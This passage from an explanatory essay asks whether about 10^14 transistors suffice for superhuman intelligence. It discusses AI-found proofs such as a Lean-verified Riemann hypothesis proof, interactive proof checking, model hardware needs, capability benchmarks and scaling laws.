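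Wang and colleagues didn't need to know how KataGo chooses its good moves to explain how it loses, so people can understand a decisive fact about a machine without understanding the rest of it. The attacks also make the word "superhuman" ambiguous, since a program can beat every professional who plays normally and still lose to an amateur who knows the attack. A test of whether 10^14 transistors can exceed human intelligence should therefore include opponents who have studied the machine to find its weaknesses.

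### What a closed game can show about general intelligence

Chess programs can reach superhuman skill with very little hardware, but this doesn't show that general intelligence would need equally little. Stockfish can do nothing except play chess. The rules also make learning unusually easy. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself and get a definite result from each, whereas a machine that designs drugs or writes laws has to wait for real-world results. Hassabis argues that AlphaGo showed DeepMind had the techniques to begin tackling real scientific problems. His claim is about methods and doesn't establish how many transistors a general mind would need.

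The evidence about understanding carries over somewhat better. It shows that a machine can reach ideas no expert had, and that experts can learn at least some of them from examples. Learning from a machine may be harder in games than it has to be, because AlphaZero has no language and can't answer questions about its plans. A machine that could talk might teach faster, if its explanations were accurate.

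In other respects, games make a machine's ideas easier to understand. A grandmaster can check an unfamiliar idea by playing it out, and already knows every piece and rule it involves. Suppose instead that a machine divided cell biology into thousands of categories that no biologist uses. Biologists would have to learn those categories before they could understand the machine's discoveries, and a handful of worked examples would no longer be enough.

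## Proofs found by AI and whether people understand them

A mathematical proof leads from agreed assumptions to a conclusion in steps that anyone can check, which makes mathematics a good test of whether a machine can go beyond people. A machine that solves an old open problem can't have memorised the answer from a human, and a computer can check every step of its proof. Mathematicians can then try to learn what the machine found, as grandmasters did with AlphaZero's chess ideas.

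### Computer proofs before AI

Mathematicians had proofs that nobody could read long before AI could find proofs. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using more than 1,000 hours of computer time. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest of them. It would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. For each arrangement, they used a computer to show that the map could be replaced by a smaller one, and that any four-colouring of the smaller map would give one for the original. The smaller map must have a four-colouring, because the original was supposed to be the smallest map without one. The original would then have one too, so no such map can exist.

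The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians were accepting the four color theorem partly on experimental evidence, because nobody could survey the whole proof. Others later cut the list of arrangements the proof had to check to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that the proof checker Coq accepts. Hardly anyone now doubts the theorem, but the mathematician Terence Tao says in HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* that it still has no conceptually clear explanation.

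A 2016 proof by Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek is far longer. It concerns colouring whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825. There are 2^7825 colourings to rule out, a number with 2,356 digits. Their program ruled them all out in two days on 800 processor cores, and the proof it produced filled 200 terabytes, 16 times what 10^14 bits of memory can hold.

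The method of this proof is easy to understand: split the problem into cases and show that each one fails. But nobody can say why the limit is 7,825 rather than some other number, and, as with the longest chess endgames, there may be no explanation shorter than the full list of cases.

### How a computer checks a proof

Most AI proofs now come with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small part of Lean, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from a few basic rules. To prove 2 + 2 = 4, for example, it uses the definition of addition, under which a + (b + 1) is the number after a + b. Since 2 + 0 is 2, 2 + 1 is the next number, 3, and 2 + 2 is the one after that, 4. Longer proofs work the same way, but with millions of such steps.

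The kernel can check a proof regardless of how it was found, so a weak program can check the work of a much more capable one. Kernels can have bugs, but programmers have written several kernels in different languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that two of them are unlikely to have the same bug.

A kernel can't check whether a theorem's formal statement means what people think it means. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026), Leo de Moura, who created Lean, said that people will still have to check that statements and definitions capture what the author intended. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, because a theorem with a million-line proof may take only one line to state.

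Checking a proof can also help people understand it. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) reports that in 2021 Lean users confirmed a complicated new proof by the German mathematician Peter Scholze, who had asked them to validate and clarify it. Scholze said afterwards that the checking had taught him what makes his proof work.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns the function

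ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum is finite when s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

The zeros determine how much the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) notes that the estimate predicts about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion and is wrong by about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error for numbers up to x is less than √x × ln x ÷ (8π) for every x above about 2,700. For a trillion, the error would be at most about 1.1 million.

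In 2008 a commenter on Aaronson's essay *The Singularity Is Far* asked how anyone could discuss greater-than-human intelligence without a clear idea of what intelligence is. Aaronson replied that people could at least recognise some signs of it, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis in a second or less. Another commenter thought this bar was much higher than necessary, because computers only ten or a hundred times better than people at designing AI would change everything.

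On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. They worked on it from 6 October to 16 November. One program, con-leche, took three minutes and 15 seconds just to check the proof, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). So Aaronson's sign hasn't appeared, but six weeks is very fast for a problem that had stood for 167 years. A month earlier, Tao had suggested that people and AI together might solve it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

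The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 for a similar problem, counting the solutions of an equation in arithmetic that keeps only remainders after division by a prime. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero many times over, as (x − 3)⁵ is zero five times over at x = 3. A nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. So if it is zero m times over at each of N solutions, then

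m × N ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D/m.

Stepanov used derivatives, the rates of change from calculus, to show that the zeros repeat. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so his method doesn't carry over directly. According to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge used a chain of transformations called theta lifts instead, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Each theta lift replaces some of the missing repetition.

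Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea of the proof as a conflict between size and divisibility. For example, a whole number divisible by 2^20 is either zero or at least 1,048,576 in size, so showing that it is smaller than that proves it is zero.

### How much of the proof was Claude's?

Alpöge says he steered the work towards the right setting, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student, and his choice of method may have been essential. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the share of zeros known to have real part 1/2 from 41.6% to 67.2%. Both the model and the method may have changed by November, so comparing the two attempts doesn't show how much Alpöge contributed.

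People may also have been closer to proving the Riemann hypothesis than they seemed. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says that mathematicians are still working through it. If the proof is correct, a human was able to prove the hypothesis without AI, and Claude's main advantage was speed.

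### From 17 million lines to six pages

Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no proof in ordinary mathematical language. The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading it at five seconds a line would take 12 years of full-time work. It takes up only 1.3 gigabytes, so 10^14 bits of memory could hold more than 9,000 copies.

The note also said that a written version had passed 250,000 pages, and several news reports repeated the number. Alpöge said three days later that it was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He added that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

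The Lean community and the volunteers who maintain Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the day after its release. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints their statement. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted the result. Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof if standard set theory is sound.

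Within a day mathematicians knew the hypothesis was true, but even Alpöge didn't fully understand why. He admitted he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof didn't answer it at all, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

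The code soon became much shorter, as the table shows.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Lean proof by Alpöge and Claude | 17.4 million lines |
| 22 November | Michael Rubinstein's explanation, still incomplete | 265 pages |
| 25 November | Readable Lean version by Luke Sernau, colleagues and Claude | about 300,000 lines |
| 25 November | Compact Lean version by the same team | about 76,000 lines |
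| By early December | Two detailed write-ups, made with much help from AI | 1,155 and 1,687 pages |
| 2 December | Olga Holtz's note on the central argument | 6 pages |

Most of the original code had little to do with the new idea. According to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, the final argument needs only 6.6% of it. The rest builds tools, many of them known mathematics that Mathlib didn't yet contain. Volunteers who tried deleting unused code could remove only about 8%. Sernau, who works at Anthropic, removed far more by expanding all the definitions into one long argument, simplifying it and repackaging the result. Some parts also needed new arguments. The compact version is less than 0.5% of the original length, and a person could read it in about 106 hours at five seconds a line.

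Reading that fast wouldn't bring understanding, and when Sernau released the compact version, no mathematician had read all of it. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that shorter code can still be very different from an argument written for people. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, did more to make the proof readable by laying out the main argument in 15 steps. Holtz, of the University of California, Berkeley, used his guide and Sernau's simplification to write *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) says that she removed the computational detail to show the central mechanism.

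A six-page account of the mechanism doesn't explain every step, but specialists can use it as a starting point for understanding the rest. The original proof was opaque when it appeared but much less so 12 days later. This is poor evidence for an intelligence beyond human comprehension, because the obstacle was mostly bad presentation.

An earlier AI proof also turned out to be simpler than it looked. In October OpenAI released 377 mathematical results at once, including a 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and it says that the zeros of the zeta function stay at least some fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. A few weeks later Radziwiłł said he could summarise the argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Jonathan Keating of Oxford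 found many familiar ideas in that proof, but Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis looked completely different to him at first glance.

AI did much of the explaining too. Claude wrote all the code and documentation for Sernau's versions, and Rubinstein used three AI systems. If people can follow superhuman mathematics only with an AI's help, it is still within human comprehension, but their understanding depends on how well the AI explains it.

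The number of results may be a bigger obstacle to understanding than the difficulty of any one proof. If a team of specialists needed two weeks to understand each of OpenAI's 377 results, one team would take more than 14 years to work through them all, and a hundred teams would take almost two months. AI could produce mathematics faster than people can absorb it, even if they were capable of understanding every proof.

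### A faster way to solve logic puzzles

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis followed a similar course. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a kind of logic puzzle with n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". The task is to determine whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, but there are 2^n choices to search.

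The best proven methods needed about 1.307^n steps. Under the hypothesis, better methods might lower the 1.307, but never below some fixed number greater than 1. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI and checked in Lean. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Unlike with the Riemann proof, there is no doubt that an AI had the main idea.

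In 2^o(n), the exponent grows more slowly than n. If, for illustration, it grew like the square root of n, a puzzle with 10,000 variables would take about 2^100, or 10^30, steps instead of about 10^1163. Even 10^30 steps would take a machine with 10^23 switching events per second at least four months, so a breakthrough in theory need not produce a useful program.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. This is good evidence that they understood the original proof, because it is hard to simplify an argument without knowing which parts matter. Fortnow also explains that many results about the hardness of other problems had assumed the hypothesis or a stronger version of it. Both have now been refuted, so those results no longer show that the problems are hard.

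Researchers had used the hypothesis for decades to argue that some computations must be slow. An argument that a machine with 10^14 transistors can't do something is likewise only as strong as its unproved assumptions.

### The cheapest network

On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. Given a set of towns and the price of each possible cable between them, the algorithm finds the cheapest set of cables that connects all the towns. A simple method sorts the cables by price and adds them from cheapest to most expensive, skipping any that would complete a loop. Sorting takes longer than reading the list, and for decades researchers had wanted a method that makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the number of cables.

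According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three researchers wrote that the main ideas behind the new algorithm were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. They described their part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying those ideas. They therefore understood the result well enough to improve it, even though they hadn't come up with it.

In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm for the same problem and proved that, up to a constant factor, it was as fast as any algorithm that makes no random choices and uses prices only by comparing them. But they couldn't say how fast that was. If the new algorithm is also of this kind, as the classic problem requires, then theirs has run in time proportional to the size of the input since 2002. People understood every instruction in it but didn't know its running time, just as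 they understand every instruction of the Turing machine Antihydra but don't know whether it halts.

### Checking a stronger machine by asking questions

A checker doesn't always need to see a full proof. It can send questions to the machine that produced the claim, called the prover, and use random tests to catch false answers.

Take the claim that exactly three of the four combinations of x and y make "x or y" true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The formula

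g(x, y) = x + y − xy

then gives 1 when "x or y" is true and 0 when it is false, so its four values should add up to 3. The checker could easily add them itself, but it can also proceed like this:

1. The prover adds up the formula for y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x open, and sends the result, x + 1. The checker puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed.
2. The checker picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 5, as the new value of x. The expression x + 1 then gives 6.
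3. The prover sends the formula with x = 5, which is 5 − 4y. The checker puts in y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 5 + 1 = 6, which matches.
4. The checker picks another random number, say y = 2, and gets 5 − 8 = −3. It works out g(5, 2) = 5 + 2 − 10 for itself and also gets −3, so it accepts.

Suppose instead that the prover claims the answer is 4. It has to send an expression whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 4, so it can't send the true one, x + 1. Any other straight line crosses the true one at no more than one point, so the two lines will differ at the random number at least 100 times out of 101. When they differ, the prover has to defend another false number in the next round. Its chance of getting away with the false claim is at most 2 in 101.

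With 100 variables there are about 10^30 combinations, far too many to add up, but the questioning takes only 100 rounds. If the checker picks from 10^18 numbers and no variable is raised to more than the tenth power, a false claim has at most a 1 in 10^15 chance of passing.

Fortnow helped invent this method with Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, and in 1990 Adi Shamir extended it to prove IP = PSPACE, the theorem that two classes of yes-or-no problems are the same. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. IP is the class of problems for which a prover of unlimited power can convince a fast checker of a true "yes" and almost never of a false one.

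A weak checker can therefore test a far stronger machine's answers to a huge range of questions without learning why they are right. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the machine can arrange the exchange so that the checker learns only that the claim is true. So someone could have excellent grounds for believing a machine's answer without understanding it at all.

The theorem has practical limits. The prover has to be able to answer the questions, which could take longer than the age of the universe for the hardest problems. The claim also has to be precise enough to turn into a formula.

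### Why mathematicians want more than a correct answer

On 11 September 2026, before the Riemann proof, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* also says that mathematicians value proofs for the understanding they give as well as for certainty.

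A famous problem is a useful proxy because people usually have to develop new ideas to solve it. They also learn from their failed attempts which steps matter and which are technical details, and that knowledge shapes the paper they write. Tao calls the knowledge that surrounds a proof its "penumbra", and a machine can produce the proof without it.

At the Stanford conference in May, Tao had proposed a practical test of understanding a proof, which was "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions". This is a better test than reading every line, because a speaker who only repeats a summary will struggle when somebody asks what would happen if one assumption changed. A group can also pass it together, with different specialists answering different questions.

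In interviews recorded before Alpöge's announcement, several mathematicians considered how they would react to a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could understand. HeadTopics reports that Jordan Ellenberg wouldn't consider a vast, unreadable proof to be a proof for him. De Moura thought it would still be a great achievement, and expected researchers to understand it by studying one part at a time. Daniel Litt said people might fail to follow such a proof because it was badly explained, or because it was so complicated that nobody could get through it in a lifetime.

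Only a proof of the second sort would be incomprehensible in practice. The Riemann proof at first looked like it might be one, but clearer explanations made its main argument accessible within two weeks. A better example would be a proof that stayed enormous after people and AI had spent years trying to shorten it. The 200-terabyte proof about coloured numbers comes closest, but it consists of a huge number of simple cases, with no sign of a deep idea.

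### Claims that no program can check

Proof checkers work because mathematicians can state exactly what they want to prove. Some questions outside mathematics allow similar checks. Engineers can prove that a program meets a written specification, and chemists can test a molecule that an AI proposes by making it and measuring what it does.

Many important claims can't be checked by proof or by experiment. If a machine recommends a tax reform because it will make people better off in 30 years, economists can't derive that from axioms, and they can't compare the same country with and without the reform. They can check the machine's arithmetic and data, but its conclusion may depend on judgements about how people will behave. A record of correct theorems would show that the machine reasons well, but not that those judgements are right.

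Even in mathematics, Lean can confirm that the Riemann hypothesis follows from the axioms, but not that an AI's ordinary-language explanation of why the proof works is accurate. Mathematicians can test such an explanation by using it to predict which other theorems the method should prove and where it should fail. Axiom Math, for example, announced on 29 November that it had extended the method to a wider family of functions. Its Lean proof assumes three outside results, so somebody has to check those against the published theorems. An economist with an AI's explanation of a tax reform has no comparable test that gives an answer within days.

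## General AI models: the hardware they need and what they can do

Claude, which helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, also writes software, drafts contracts and answers medical questions. Models like it come closer to general intelligence than any other kind of machine, and running a large one takes only about a tenth of 100 trillion transistors.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, passes them through dozens of layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. A program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. The layers multiply by numbers called parameters. To set them, developers have the model predict the next token in a vast amount of text and adjust every parameter slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. They then train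 it further on tasks, rewarding answers that pass a test or that a judge prefers.

### Fitting a model into the budget

At 8 bits per parameter and one transistor per bit, a model with a trillion parameters needs 8 trillion transistors of memory, or 8% of the 100 trillion. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their best models, but they do for many open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Mistral (2025) says its Large 3 model has 675 billion parameters, which would need 5.4%. The Next Web (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the successor has a trillion parameters, which would need 8%.

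Kimi K2, released in 2025 by the Chinese company Moonshot, also had a trillion parameters. Moonshot released a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). At 8 bits per parameter, 10^14 bits can hold 12.5 trillion parameters, so K3.1 Pro would exceed that limit only if it were more than twelve times as large as K2.

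A running model also needs working memory, because for each token it reads, it stores numbers that it uses to process later tokens. DeepSeek's V3 model stores about 70 kilobytes per token and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B about 516, so a million tokens take between 70 and 516 gigabytes. A trillion-parameter model with a million tokens in memory would fit on four to six of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs.

| What the transistors are for | Number | Share of 10^14 |
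|---|---|---|
| Parameters of Mistral Large 3, 4 bits each | 2.7 trillion | 2.7% |
| Parameters of Mistral Large 3, 8 bits each | 5.4 trillion | 5.4% |
| Parameters of Mistral Large 4, 8 bits each | 8 trillion | 8% |
| Eight H200 GPUs with their memory, enough to run Large 3 | 9.7 trillion | 9.7% |
| Four to six Rubins, enough for a trillion parameters and a million tokens | 11–17 trillion | 11–17% |
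| The 3,000 H200 GPUs that trained Large 3 | 3,600 trillion | 3,600% |

Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 H200s, an older Nvidia GPU, but the finished model runs on a single server, which normally holds eight GPUs. At peak 16-bit speeds, the 35-Rubin machine would need about 21 months to do one month of that cluster's work. It would also be short of memory. The usual training method keeps about 16 bytes per parameter, or 10.8 terabytes for Large 3, and the 35 Rubins hold 10.1 terabytes.

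The hardware used for training affects whether anybody can find suitable parameters, but it doesn't affect K, the smallest sufficient number of transistors, because a machine may start with parameters that a much larger one found.

AI companies also run thousands of copies of a model at once. Several conversations can share one set of parameters, so the 35 Rubins could hold a trillion-parameter model and between 17 and 130 conversations of a million tokens each. That is enough for a small team of agents, which are models that use software on their own to carry out long tasks. If a thousand agents took six weeks to solve a problem, a hundred agents running at the same speed would take more than a year.

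### Superhuman at what?

In some ways, a model using a tenth of the 100 trillion transistors is already superhuman. Mistral describes Large 4 as fluent in more than 160 languages and able to take in a million tokens at once, which is longer than *War and Peace*. No person can do either, but these abilities show breadth and memory, which a large library also has. It is harder to tell how well models do work that takes a capable person days.

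One common measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the time a human expert takes, at which a model should succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times people on software tasks, has models try the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures. The curve has the form

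P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and b determines how quickly success falls off. If h is 27 hours and b is 1, the model should succeed at 80% of tasks that take an expert just under seven hours, but at only 20% of tasks that take 108 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025, and the paper found that it was doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace it would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in less than two years.

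The horizon becomes harder to estimate as models improve, because the estimate depends on having tasks that they fail. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, including 31 that took people eight hours or more, but still found few that the latest models couldn't do. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of a model whose horizon could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

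Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in earlier years came from crossing this range.

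A long time horizon, however precisely measured, is also weak evidence of superhuman intelligence, because a task that takes an expert 27 hours is one that an expert can do. Comparing the quality of the work directly gives better evidence. Kinniment and colleagues did this for coding and optimization tasks and found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested.

Models do much worse on the everyday work of an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. If those tasks were comparable with METR's, the agents' 50% horizon would be about two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's highest figure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data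 that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do because they favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark.

Naam is right about the size of the gap, but the gap doesn't set an upper limit on ability. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on the shorter tasks in seven months. Their success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

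### Choosing experiments

Deciding what to try next takes more judgement than solving a problem somebody else has set. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this ability separately from programming. The model under test proposes an experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, carries it out and reports the result. The model then proposes another experiment, until it has used 40 hours on one GPU or five days have passed. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt at each task serves as the standard.

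A model's score depends mainly on how much computation it saves. If an expert reaches a result after 40 hours of GPU time and the model reaches it after 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

That is the clearest evidence so far that a general model can beat experts at part of scientific judgement. It covers only eight tasks, with an average of three experts on each, so the best expert on a task is far below the best in the world. The models were also weak at telling real improvements from luck. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored gains smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

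Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how much they owed to published work. It judged that none contained an invented component. The human submissions contained none either; 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed a part. A 40-hour test may be a poor way to detect invention.

### Work that nobody can mark automatically

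Every TasteVal task has a score that lets the researcher see whether an idea worked. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The comparison is also unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores.

Other tests show clearer weaknesses. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In August, Anthropic published a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Models agreed with experienced researchers about which proposal was better 60% of the time, compared with 77% for other human researchers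 and 50% for random guessing.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They still expect AI's abilities to improve quickly. The gap most likely comes from the training method, which works best when a program can grade millions of answers. Nobody can grade millions of research directions, since each may take years to prove right or wrong.

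If that is the reason, the missing ability depends more on what the parameters contain than on how many transistors hold them. This would support the claim that 10^14 transistors are enough, though it is only an inference. As of late 2026, no public model is better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

### Does ability arrive at a threshold?

More parameters and more training text make a model better at predicting text, and the improvement is remarkably regular. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, expressed this as a formula, known as a scaling law. Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected its constants:

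L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L, the loss, measures how badly the model predicts: a loss of L means that it gives the correct next token a typical probability of e^(−L). The 1.817 stands for the unpredictability of the text itself. With 15 trillion tokens of training text, the formula gives these values:

| Parameters | Share of 10^14 transistors at 8 bits | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
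|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.008% | 2.20 | 11.0% |
| 70 billion | 0.56% | 1.93 | 14.5% |
| 1 trillion | 8% | 1.88 | 15.3% |
| 12.5 trillion | 100% | 1.86 | 15.5% |

By this formula, using the whole budget instead of 8% of it would hardly improve predictions unless the training text grew too. The last two rows are well beyond the models the researchers measured, and the formula ignores later training on tasks. More importantly, it doesn't give the loss at which a model can do algebra.

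Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from smaller models. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no arithmetic problems right, but performance rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. If such jumps were common, a machine slightly larger than today's might suddenly acquire a kind of thought that nobody expected.

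Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that reported leaps in ability come from the way tests are scored. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of a perfect answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Counting correct digits would show steady progress, but giving credit only for perfect answers makes it look like a sudden leap. They showed that many of the reported leaps disappeared when they changed the measure.

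This didn't end the dispute. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models scored no better than chance on several exams until their loss fell below a certain value. The jump remained when they used smoother measures. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well, so the threshold depended on how well a model had learned rather than on how many parameters it had.

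TasteVal is a newer example of how much the apparent rate of progress depends on the measure. The compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. But in the same runs, the quality of their final results relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant break in the trend.

A slight gain in a model's quality can greatly increase its compute multiplier because experts improve slowly near the end of a run. Say the expert's score is 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40. A model that scores 5% higher at every moment will be above 0.99 after 20 hours, almost the expert's 40-hour score, so its compute multiplier nearly doubles.

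All-or-nothing scoring can still be the right choice, because a single false step invalidates a proof and a program that crashes is useless. If an argument needs 1,000 correct steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it will almost never get the whole argument right. At 99.9% per step it succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 99.99% about 90%. A model could therefore start solving famous problems quite suddenly after years of gradual improvement, by making fewer mistakes in the same sort of steps as before rather than by acquiring a new kind of mind.

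### Better software, fewer transistors

Any such threshold falls as software improves. Since May 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on the same hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the time has fallen from about 45 minutes to less than two, a 33-fold gain in 82 steps. Each step cut the time by about 4% on average. If the improved method also worked with fewer processors, about a thirtieth of the original arithmetic hardware could do the training in 45 minutes.

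This is one small model, and some of the techniques that speed up its training may not work on large ones. The budget also applies to the machine that runs the finished model, not the one that trains it, and for running a model the number of parameters matters most. *Densing law of LLMs* (Xiao et al., 2025) estimates that the number of parameters needed for a given benchmark score halves about every 3.5 months. After a year at that rate, a model with 93 billion parameters could match one with a trillion, and its memory would take 0.7% of the budget instead of 8%.

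Benchmark scores can overstate the ability of small models, because developers may train them on similar questions. Small models also have less room for facts, but facts need little storage. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that a well-trained model stores about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. They estimate that seven billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. At 8 bits per parameter and one transistor per bit, storing those parameters would take 0.06% of 10^14 transistors.

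Storing parameters less precisely saves transistors too. Mistral offers a version of Large 3 with 4 bits per parameter, which halves the memory it needs. Precision can't be reduced much further, because even a parameter with only two possible values needs one bit.

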